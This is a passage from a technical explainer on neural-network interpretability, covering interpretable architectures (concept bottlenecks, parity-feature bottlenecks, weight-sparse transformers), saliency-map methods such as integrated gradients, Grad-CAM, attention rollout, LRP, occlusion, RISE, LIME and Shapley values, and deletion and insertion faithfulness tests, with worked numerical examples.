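Steerling-8B scores about 6 percentage points (11% in relative terms) below the 57.8% average of the six other models, and nearly 16 points below the best of them. The gap is wider after instruction training. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% and five comparable models average 45.4%.

Some of the difference must come from compute, and some comes from mistakes unrelated to concepts, so these gaps do not measure how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. Late in the main run, for example, the training program hid so many tokens that the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or computer code. The 150-billion-token stage that followed repaired much of this damage. Isolating the effect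 of the concept module would require a plain 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text in the same way, and none of the six models meets those conditions.

### A sparse layer before every feed-forward block

A concept module at the end of a network reveals nothing about the steps before it. Those steps are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network appears to represent many more features than it has hidden values, so each value takes part in many features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features after training, using large dictionaries of patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several known problems with them, including features that differ from one training run to the next. It is also uncertain whether the network uses the features an autoencoder finds.

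Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, build the dictionary into the network. In their ParityTransformer, a bottleneck before every feed-forward block replaces the incoming vector with a weighted sum of a few dictionary features. The block receives only this sum, so it must compute its output from the selected features.

The larger ParityTransformer has 1.3 billion parameters and uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, so an ordinary learned dictionary of a million features would take about 2 billion numbers for each layer, more than the rest of the model. The model therefore calculates each feature's vector from the feature's index number when needed.

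The numbers in such a vector differ only in sign. To find a sign, the program writes the feature's index in binary and counts the ones in certain positions. The sign is plus if the count is even and minus if it is odd. Feature 5, for instance, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and third digits gets a plus, while one that depends on the first and second gets a minus. Mack and colleagues choose the positions so that any two features are nearly perpendicular. With 2,048 coordinates, the overlap between two features is at most 0.045, on a scale where identical features have an overlap of 1.

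Scoring a million features for every token would also be slow, so the program arranges them in levels. It scores all the features at the top level and keeps the strongest, then does the same at the next level with only the features linked to the ones it kept. This avoids most of the scoring, but the search may miss a relevant feature if none of the features above it scored well.

Mack and colleagues report that the ParityTransformer's features do at least as well as those of a sparse autoencoder at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a known property of the text. The ParityTransformer did better at steering and fine-grained interventions. It also showed less absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

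Nobody names the features, so training cannot teach them merely to match a label. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, and the design relies on the hypothesis that almost any set of nearly perpendicular features will become meaningful if the network can use only a few at a time. Mack and colleagues also found that a feature usually has unrelated meanings when its weight is positive and when it is negative, so they treat it as two features. The bottlenecks constrain only what the feed-forward blocks receive, so the attention blocks are as hard to interpret as before.

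Mack and colleagues estimate that training ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer reached a loss of 2.808 after training on 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary model of the same size reached almost the same loss, 2.828, after only 3 billion. ParityTransformer therefore used 6.7 times as much data, and each token presumably also takes longer to process.

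ParityTransformer's developers see no obvious limit on its abilities, because it matched or beat the ordinary model on the benchmarks they tried. However, the ordinary model had barely begun to learn. With 20 billion training tokens of its own, it would have reached a clearly lower loss, and the experiment does not show how much compute a ParityTransformer would need to match that. A ParityTransformer variant with extra loss terms meant to make the features clearer had 26.4% accuracy instead of 31.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy and transparency therefore trade off within the design as well as between it and an ordinary model.

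### Networks made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections between units in small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one parameter in 1,000, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to trace.

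The tests used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and the connections between them, that could do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss on general Python code.

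The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 units and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention block uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where that signal raises the score of the matching closing mark.

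Such a circuit may not describe what the full network does. Pruning finds a small set of units that gets the answers right, but those units could reach the answers differently from the full network. Freezing almost every unit at its average also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which violates Madsen and colleagues' condition of validity. Gao and colleagues partly address these concerns with the opposite test. When they froze only the circuit's units, performance on the task collapsed, so the full network does need those units.

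A better test is to use a circuit to predict something new about the full network. One circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would lose track of nesting in long lists, and the full, unpruned network did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence for that circuit, but the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

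Circuits also describe only selected tasks, so they can miss what a connection does elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single parameters across ordinary text and code. They set one parameter to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the parameter matters. They then restored the parameter only where the rule applied.

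Suppose removing a parameter raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss back to within 0.001 of the original. The rule then recovers 90% of the effect. To pass, a rule must recover at least 75%, and restoring the parameter everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that always applied would pass without explaining anything.

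About 15% of the nonzero parameters in Gao and colleagues' model reliably had such a rule on text that the language model had not seen. For a fairer comparison between two models with the same architecture but different sparsity, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero parameters still have no short description that passes. A rule also specifies only when a parameter matters, not what it does.

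Gao and colleagues say their models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the abilities of leading models. Mack and colleagues cite an estimate from the same work that training takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model. One reason is that setting most parameters to zero saves little computation during training, because the program still calculates updates for every parameter before discarding most of them. Larger models had both lower loss and smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

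### Putting the costs on one scale

A gap in loss and a multiple of compute can describe the same cost. With the power law above, a model whose loss is higher by a fraction g needs this much more compute to catch up:

compute multiple = (1 + g)^(1/b)

If b = 0.060, as Madsen and colleagues found for ordinary next-token models, a model whose loss is 1% higher needs 1.18 times the compute to match the lower loss. A 2% gap requires 1.39 times the compute, and a 5% gap requires 2.3 times. Closing a small gap in loss can therefore take considerably more compute, and overlapping benchmark curves do not rule out such a gap.

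The same formula can convert a compute multiple into the increase in loss for a developer with a fixed budget. The ParityTransformer's multiple of 8 to 14 would mean a loss roughly 13% to 17% higher than an ordinary model's, and the weight-sparse models' multiple of 100 to 1,000 would mean a loss 32% to 51% higher. These conversions are rough because b varies between kinds of model and nobody has trained the sparse designs at large scale.

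| Design | What a person can read | Scale reached | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Named and unnamed concepts just before the output | 8 billion parameters | About 4% of parameters, plus a small offset in loss |
| ParityTransformer | Unnamed features before each feed-forward block | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Individual connections throughout the network | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | 100 to 1,000 times the training compute |

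The loss of accuracy grows with the amount of computation that the readable structure covers. Three designs from three groups are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a constraint on the last step leaves the earlier layers unconstrained. Steerling-8B's small loss is therefore not evidence that a fully readable language model would also lose little accuracy.

Gao and colleagues have tried to avoid losing accuracy by leaving the ordinary model unchanged. They train a separate weight-sparse model, together with "bridges" that translate between the hidden values of the two networks at every layer, so that a person can study the sparse model in place of the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model's circuits explain the ordinary model only as far as the two compute their answers in the same way.

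## How saliency maps are computed

Computing a saliency map doesn't change the model or its accuracy. Most methods belong to four families. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Class activation maps combine the values in a late layer of an image network. Attention and relevance methods trace the output back through the layers. Perturbation methods remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. Different methods can give very different maps for the same prediction.

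### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the class score S is a weighted sum of the pixel values x. The size of each weight shows how strongly the score responds to that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one photograph a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the gradient of the class score:

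saliency of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

To compute a saliency map, a program runs the network forward once to get the score, then works backward once through the layers to get the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel's colour values. Each pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three gradients.

The approximation holds only near the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has a single input:

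f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based saliency map gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a bird classifier if a beak is so clearly curved that slightly more or less curvature does not change the output.

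A common variant multiplies each input by its gradient. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the input adds to the score. But if the gradient is zero, the product is zero too, however large the input. Any pixel whose value is zero also scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Many programs first subtract the average colour of the training pictures, but then pixels of that colour score zero instead.

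Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a pixel can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the picture:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) × sum of the gradients at x + noise

*SmoothGrad* reports good results with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and little visible difference from using more than 50 copies. In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 takes x below 1, where the gradient is 1, in about 16% of copies, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it gives practically 0. The result therefore describes a neighbourhood of the input, and the user sets its size by choosing the noise level. Noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some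 of the remaining speckle to this.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object. They accepted that the speckle might accurately show a network relying on scattered pixels, so a smoother map is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the network. Display choices also affect how a map looks. Smilkov and colleagues capped the highest values at the 99th percentile because a map can otherwise look almost entirely black. For ordinary photographs they showed absolute values, which gave clearer pictures but hid whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

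### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, deals with flat regions by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing here", such as a black picture. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

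In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input is 2 away from the baseline, so the input gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

In practice, a program adds up gradients at separate points, usually 20 to 300 of them, so the method takes that many times as much computation as a plain gradient. With 20 evenly spaced points the example gives 0.9, and with 40 it gives 0.95, if the software treats the gradient at the corner x = 1 as zero. Users can detect such errors by checking completeness, the property that the exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the computed scores don't add up to this difference, users need more points.

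Completeness also shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. With one input, the score must equal f(2) − f(x′):

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These scores are all valid. Each explains the difference between the output of 1 and the output at a particular baseline, so a score means little unless the reader knows its baseline.

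For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline, because a black picture contains no objects and gives a class score near zero. But a black pixel in the input then matches the baseline and always gets an attribution of zero, so a black ball wouldn't show up on the map. A picture of random noise would also contain no objects, though they expect black to give cleaner edges. A good baseline needs more than a low class score. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map computed from that baseline could show traces of the alteration.

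Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by listing properties that a good explanation should have, because they found that experiments could not distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. They proved that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play equal roles. The proof takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't show how to choose one.

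### Class activation maps

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so its layers keep the picture's layout. Its last convolutional layer produces grids called feature maps, each of which may respond to something like beaks or leaves. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju et al.) computes its saliency map from these grids instead of from the pixels.

The program first computes the gradient of the class score (before softmax) with respect to every number in the feature maps. It averages the gradients over all positions in each map, which gives map Aᵏ a single weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative values with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph:

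Grad-CAM = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Suppose a feature map that detects beaks has a value of 4 at one position and a weight of 0.5, and one that detects leaves has a value of 2 at another position and a weight of −0.3. The weighted sums are 2 at the beak and −0.6 at the leaf. Grad-CAM's last step sets negative sums to 0, which removes evidence against the class, so a reader can't tell the leaf from an empty patch of sky.

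Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, because the gradient only has to reach the last convolutional layer. If the network averages each feature map over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages, the class score is the average of the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU, apart from constants. Each value then shows exactly what one position in the last layer contributed.

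In other networks, averaging the gradients can lose information. If a feature map's gradient is positive at the beak and negative elsewhere, the average may be zero, and the feature map then contributes nothing to the saliency map even though the network used it. The saliency map is also coarse. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is enough to point to the head but not to show the curve of the beak. Selvaraju and colleagues added detail by multiplying the map by guided backpropagation. But in Adebayo and colleagues' test, guided backpropagation still traced the junco after randomisation, which is a reason to distrust that detail.

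### Attention rollout

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The standard version adds a class token, which has no image content, and computes the label from only that token's final hidden values. In each attention block, every token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A block usually has several heads, each with its own weights.

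Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It combines the weights from all layers into one map. For each layer, the program averages the heads' weights into a table A. Each token also keeps the numbers it already had, so the program mixes A in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which represents a token keeping its own content. It then multiplies the tables together:

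R(layer) = (½A + ½I) × R(previous layer)

The class token's row of the final table is the saliency map. Suppose that in both layers of a small network, the class token gives a weight of 0.6 to the beak patch, 0.2 to a background patch and 0.2 to itself, and each patch attends only to itself. After one layer, the class token's row is 0.3 for the beak, 0.1 for the background and 0.6 for itself. After two layers, it is 0.48 for the beak, 0.16 for the background and 0.36 for itself.

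Rollout needs only a forward pass and a small amount of multiplication. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. By their formulas, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for attention flow.

Rollout does not use the class score, so it gives the same map for "curlew" as for "godwit", a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes. It also ignores the feed-forward blocks and assumes that tokens mix in proportion to the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of the hidden values.

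### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights may not explain a model's predictions, even though the model computes them anyway and uses them to determine what to combine. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed their use as explanations in 2019, based on two findings that Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. Attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and very different weights could produce similar predictions. If a model would still have classified a review as positive with its attention on other words, it is hard to argue that the words it attended to were the reason.

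Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that the conclusion depends on how one defines and tests an explanation. An explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. Two sets of weights can both lead to the right answer, just as a birder could identify a curlew by its beak or its call, and finding the second set doesn't show that the model failed to use the first.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish that high attention means high importance. A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the effect its information would have at full strength. Suppose a token with a weight of 0.9 would add 0.1 to the class score at full strength, while a token with a weight of 0.1 would add 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with less attention matters more. Information can also reach the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues had made this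 point in 2017 about older translation models, which passed information through a memory as well as through attention.

Later methods try to include what raw weights leave out. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) call raw attention unreliable and describe methods that multiply each weight by the size of the information it carries. Attention weights correctly measure how much a head took from each token, but it is a mistake to treat that as the token's effect on the answer.

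### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the input. If unit i contributes z(i,j) to unit j, a common form of the rule is:

relevance of i = sum over j of [z(i,j) / (total input to j + ε)] × relevance of j

If a unit has a relevance of 4 and received contributions of 6 and 2 from two other units, those units get relevances of 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the effects of ε and any constants. But if the contributions were 6 and −5, the shares would be 24 and −20, because the rule divides by the sum of the contributions, which is only 1. The constant ε limits such large values but loses some relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language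 Models* (2025) explains that for a function like ReLU, which acts on one number at a time, the usual rule passes the relevance through unchanged.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the information they select. The simplest such product is F(x) = x × x. At x = 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the output. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and others published in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the two factors, so each gets 4.5 and the total is 9 again. It also replaces the softmax that produces the attention weights with a linear approximation. According to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), one backward pass is enough to compute such scores as the input times a modified gradient. Jantsch and colleagues use the same softmax approximation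 and accept that their scores no longer add up exactly.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) treats one factor as fixed. If the first x in x × x is frozen at 3, the function becomes 3 × x and the score is 3 × 3 = 9. In attention, freezing the weights keeps the effect of the selected information but ignores how the input determined the selection. If the word "not" works mainly by redirecting attention to another word, the score misses that effect.

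Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function. A related method, DeepLIFT, has the same problem. It compares each unit's value with its value at a baseline and passes back ratios of the differences. These two functions are equal for all inputs:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are equal for all inputs. Both output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and both output 0 at a baseline of zero. DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's inconsistency is a defect if the aim is to explain how the output depends on the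 input, but less clearly a defect if the aim is to describe the steps that a particular network took.

### Why methods for convolutional networks can break on transformers

Grad-CAM gives an empty map when applied to the final patch values of a standard vision transformer. The class score depends only on the class token, so its gradient with respect to those patch values is zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual remedy of applying Grad-CAM to the values that enter the last block, where the class token still uses information from the patches.

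This network's class token combines the patches through a softmax instead of averaging over positions before the output, so the simple relation that makes Grad-CAM exact in some convolutional networks no longer holds. A variant called Grad-CAM++ is even more fragile because it weights each position by a ratio of second and third derivatives, and the denominator can come close to zero when every token attends to every other. On MaxViT, a transformer with attention across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images.

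Other transformers restrict attention to small windows. Swin, a widely used example, has no class token, so rollout has no row to read the map from. AttnLRP's published software has no rules for windowed attention. Gradients can still be computed, but they pass through the windows, and Nishankar and colleagues saw a texture in the maps that lines up with the window layout. Grad-CAM works on Swin's last layer, but the grid there is only 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

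A cell's position in the map may also no longer match a position in the image. In EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, every position can draw on the whole image. In a small check on 20 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of EfficientViT's last-layer features varied about half as much across positions as Swin's. A bright Grad-CAM cell in the corner may therefore reflect evidence from the middle of the image.

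Finally, cutting the picture into patches can leave a grid pattern in pixel-level maps. DAVE reduces this pattern by averaging maps from many copies of the picture. Each copy is slightly rotated or shifted and has noise added, and the rotation or shift is reversed in its map before averaging. Features such as a beak then line up across the maps, but the grid doesn't, so it blurs. The averaging would presumably also blur a real dependence on where in the frame something appears.

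### Removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on any architecture. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method is called occlusion:

score of a region = output for the full picture − output with the region covered

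In one photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the network's probability for "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

Occlusion needs a forward pass for every position of the square. A 16-pixel square moving in steps of 8 pixels across a 224 × 224 pixel picture has 27 × 27 = 729 positions. The grey square is also a baseline input, and it may look unlike anything in the training data. Occlusion also misses redundant evidence. If a network can recognise a curlew by either its beak or its wings, covering only one doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero.

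RISE, by Vitali Petsiuk and others, covers many parts at once. It creates thousands of random masks, runs the model on each masked picture, and gives every pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible:

score of a pixel = sum of (output × mask at that pixel) / (number of masks × average mask value)

RISE's random masks sometimes hide both the beak and the wings, so it can detect when one serves as backup evidence for the other. A pixel with no effect gets a score equal to the average output over all masks, rather than zero, so only differences between pixels are meaningful. With too few masks, those differences are partly due to chance.

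LIME, by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, first divides the picture into regions of similar pixels. It switches random regions off and fits a linear model to the results:

output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z is 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one, and the weights w are the saliency scores. Pictures closer to the original count more in the fit. LIME's map therefore describes the linear model, and is faithful to the network only where the linear model fits it well. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond a flat region of the function.

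Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs and gains. To compute them, one starts from the baseline, restores the parts of the input one at a time, and credits each part with the change it causes in the output. A part's score is its average credit over all possible orders. As in integrated gradients, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the baseline.

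Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it stays smaller than x₂ as both inputs increase from the baseline. Shapley values give half the credit to each input, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

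Shapley values handle the curlew better than occlusion does, but they hide something else:

| The network's rule for "curlew" | Occlusion (beak, wings) | Shapley (beak, wings) |
|---|---|---|
| Curved beak or brown wings | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Curved beak and brown wings | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The table is for a bird with both features and an output of 1 or 0. Two opposite rules produce the same Shapley map because a single number per part can't show how the parts interact.

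The amount of computation is also a serious obstacle. Ten regions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts. Programs therefore sample a few orders, but each order still takes one run per part. *AtMan* (2023) reports that LIME and SHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) take several hundred thousand runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

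Nishankar and colleagues timed most of these methods on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Method | Main computation | Average time per map |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients of several noisy copies | 21 ms |
| Grad-CAM | One partial backward pass | 27 ms |
| Plain gradient | One backward pass | 32 ms |
| Attention rollout | One forward pass | 41 ms |
| AttnLRP | One modified backward pass | 57 ms |
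| Integrated gradients | Gradients at many points | 480 ms |
| RISE | Many masked pictures | 670 ms |
| LIME | Many masked pictures and a linear fit | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion | One run per position | 11 s |

The times for rollout and AttnLRP come from a single network, and the others are averages over eight networks. Small differences mean little. For example, SmoothGrad took less time than one plain gradient but cannot need less arithmetic, so its lower time must come from how the software ran it. The large differences also depend on settings, such as the number of masks.

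### Scores for words

For text, the gradient has one value for each number in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. To get a single score for the token, a program multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products. With an embedding of (0.5, −1, 2) and a gradient of (2, 1, 0.5), the score is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Integrated gradients sums over the embedding in the same way.

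Sundararajan and colleagues found a surprising rule when they applied integrated gradients to a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they need. The phrase "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data.

The baseline is harder to choose for text than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a word with no importance. Deleting the word avoids the artificial embedding but may leave an ungrammatical sentence.

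Shilpika and colleagues avoid a single baseline by averaging over everything that could have stood in the word's place:

score = log [P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that word unknown)]

Take the prompt "The bird with the curved beak is a" and the answer "curlew". Suppose the only words that fit in place of "curved" are "curved", "long" and "straight", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the probability of "curlew" is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02 with each word respectively. The weighted average is 0.106, so the score of "curved" is log(0.20/0.106), or about 0.63. All the replacements are plausible text, at least if the model judges them well. But the full sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary, so calculating it exactly would take a lot of computation.

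A classifier gives one answer, but a language model generates many tokens, each with its own saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues found that when a model translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning" and "und" on "and". An answer of 200 tokens has 200 maps, which are tedious to read one by one.

### GLIMPSE: one map for a whole answer

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines these maps for models that answer questions about images. These models put the image patches, the question and their own answer into one sequence of tokens, so the same calculation can score all three.

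GLIMPSE computes the gradient of each answer token's score with respect to every attention weight. It multiplies the weights by their gradients and keeps only the positive results, so a large weight counts only if increasing it would make the token more likely. This makes the map specific to one token, which rollout cannot do. GLIMPSE then combines the heads, giving more influence to those whose attention falls where the gradients are large, and sums the layers, giving more influence to later layers and those with larger gradients.

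The last step merges the maps of all the answer's tokens:

weight of a token = (confidence × link to the question) / sum of the same product over all tokens

image map = sum of (weight × image map of that token)

A token's confidence is the probability the model gave it, and its link to the question is the average relevance of the question's tokens to it. Suppose the answer is "a curlew". If "a" has a confidence of 0.9 and a link of 0.1, and "curlew" has 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.09 and 0.24, so the map for "curlew" makes up 73% of the final map. The program runs one backward pass per answer token, far fewer runs than LIME or SHAP would take.

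In one of Shen's examples, a model listed the food in some dishes and mentioned noodles that were not there. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing like noodles in it, which helps to locate the error. The model had little confidence in the word, so that word's map barely affected the combined map. Shen counts this as an advantage, but someone who looks only at the combined map could miss evidence of a mistake.

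GLIMPSE has more adjustable parts than the older methods, and Shen reports the settings that gave the best results. Without the preference for later layers, the maps no longer matched where people look in the picture and tended slightly to highlight areas people look at less. Agreement with people measures only plausibility, so Shen tested faithfulness separately with deletion and insertion scores, which track the model's confidence as patches of the picture are removed or restored.

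## Testing saliency maps by removing parts of the input

If a network predicted "curlew" because of a curved beak, removing the beak should lower the network's confidence more than removing a patch of sky. Researchers use this idea to test saliency maps without knowing what the network relies on. They remove the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measure how the output changes. However, the output may change because the removal damaged the input rather than because evidence is missing.

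### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two versions of this test that are still widely used. They were designed to avoid human judgement, because comparing a saliency map with a box that a person drew around a car would penalise a map that correctly showed the model relying on the road.

To compute the deletion score, a program blacks out the pixels a few at a time, starting with the ones the map ranks highest. After each step, it records the network's probability for the class originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a lower score is better because it means the probability fell early.

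Suppose a network gives "curlew" a probability of 0.9, and removing successive quarters of the picture lowers it to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The area under each segment is its width times the average of its two ends:

area = 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375

A map that ranked the sky first might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for an area of 0.61. Some researchers instead average the probabilities measured after each removal, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) do in *Learn to Rank*, which gives 0.275 for the first curve. The two formulas agree closely with hundreds of steps, but not with four.

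The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area under the curve is good. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur here because an oval region restored to a plain canvas has sharp edges and can look like a balloon. They used a constant colour for deletion because blurring a small region hardly removes it, since a good classifier can work out the missing detail from the surroundings.

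On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE did best on both measures, but the comparison did not include a random ranking of the pixels, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods did well. RISE may also have an advantage because it makes its maps by masking images, as the test does.

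The area under the curve depends on the network's confidence as well as on the map. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for a model that answers questions about images, therefore rescales the likelihood of the answer using its values for the original image and a blank one.

Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the beak 0.9 and everything else 0.1 gets the same scores as one that gives the beak 0.9 and everything else 0.8, if both rank the pixels in the same order. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two maps of one picture, one of which highlights far more than the network needs. Their insertion scores are 0.981 and 0.986, and both have a deletion score of 0.118.

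The two scores can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Many researchers combine two curves for this reason. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) remove patches in two separate runs, one starting with the most important and the other with the least important, and report the difference between the areas under the two curves. Their method had the largest difference on ImageNet, 0.382 against 0.369 for the runner-up, but the runner-up was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better).

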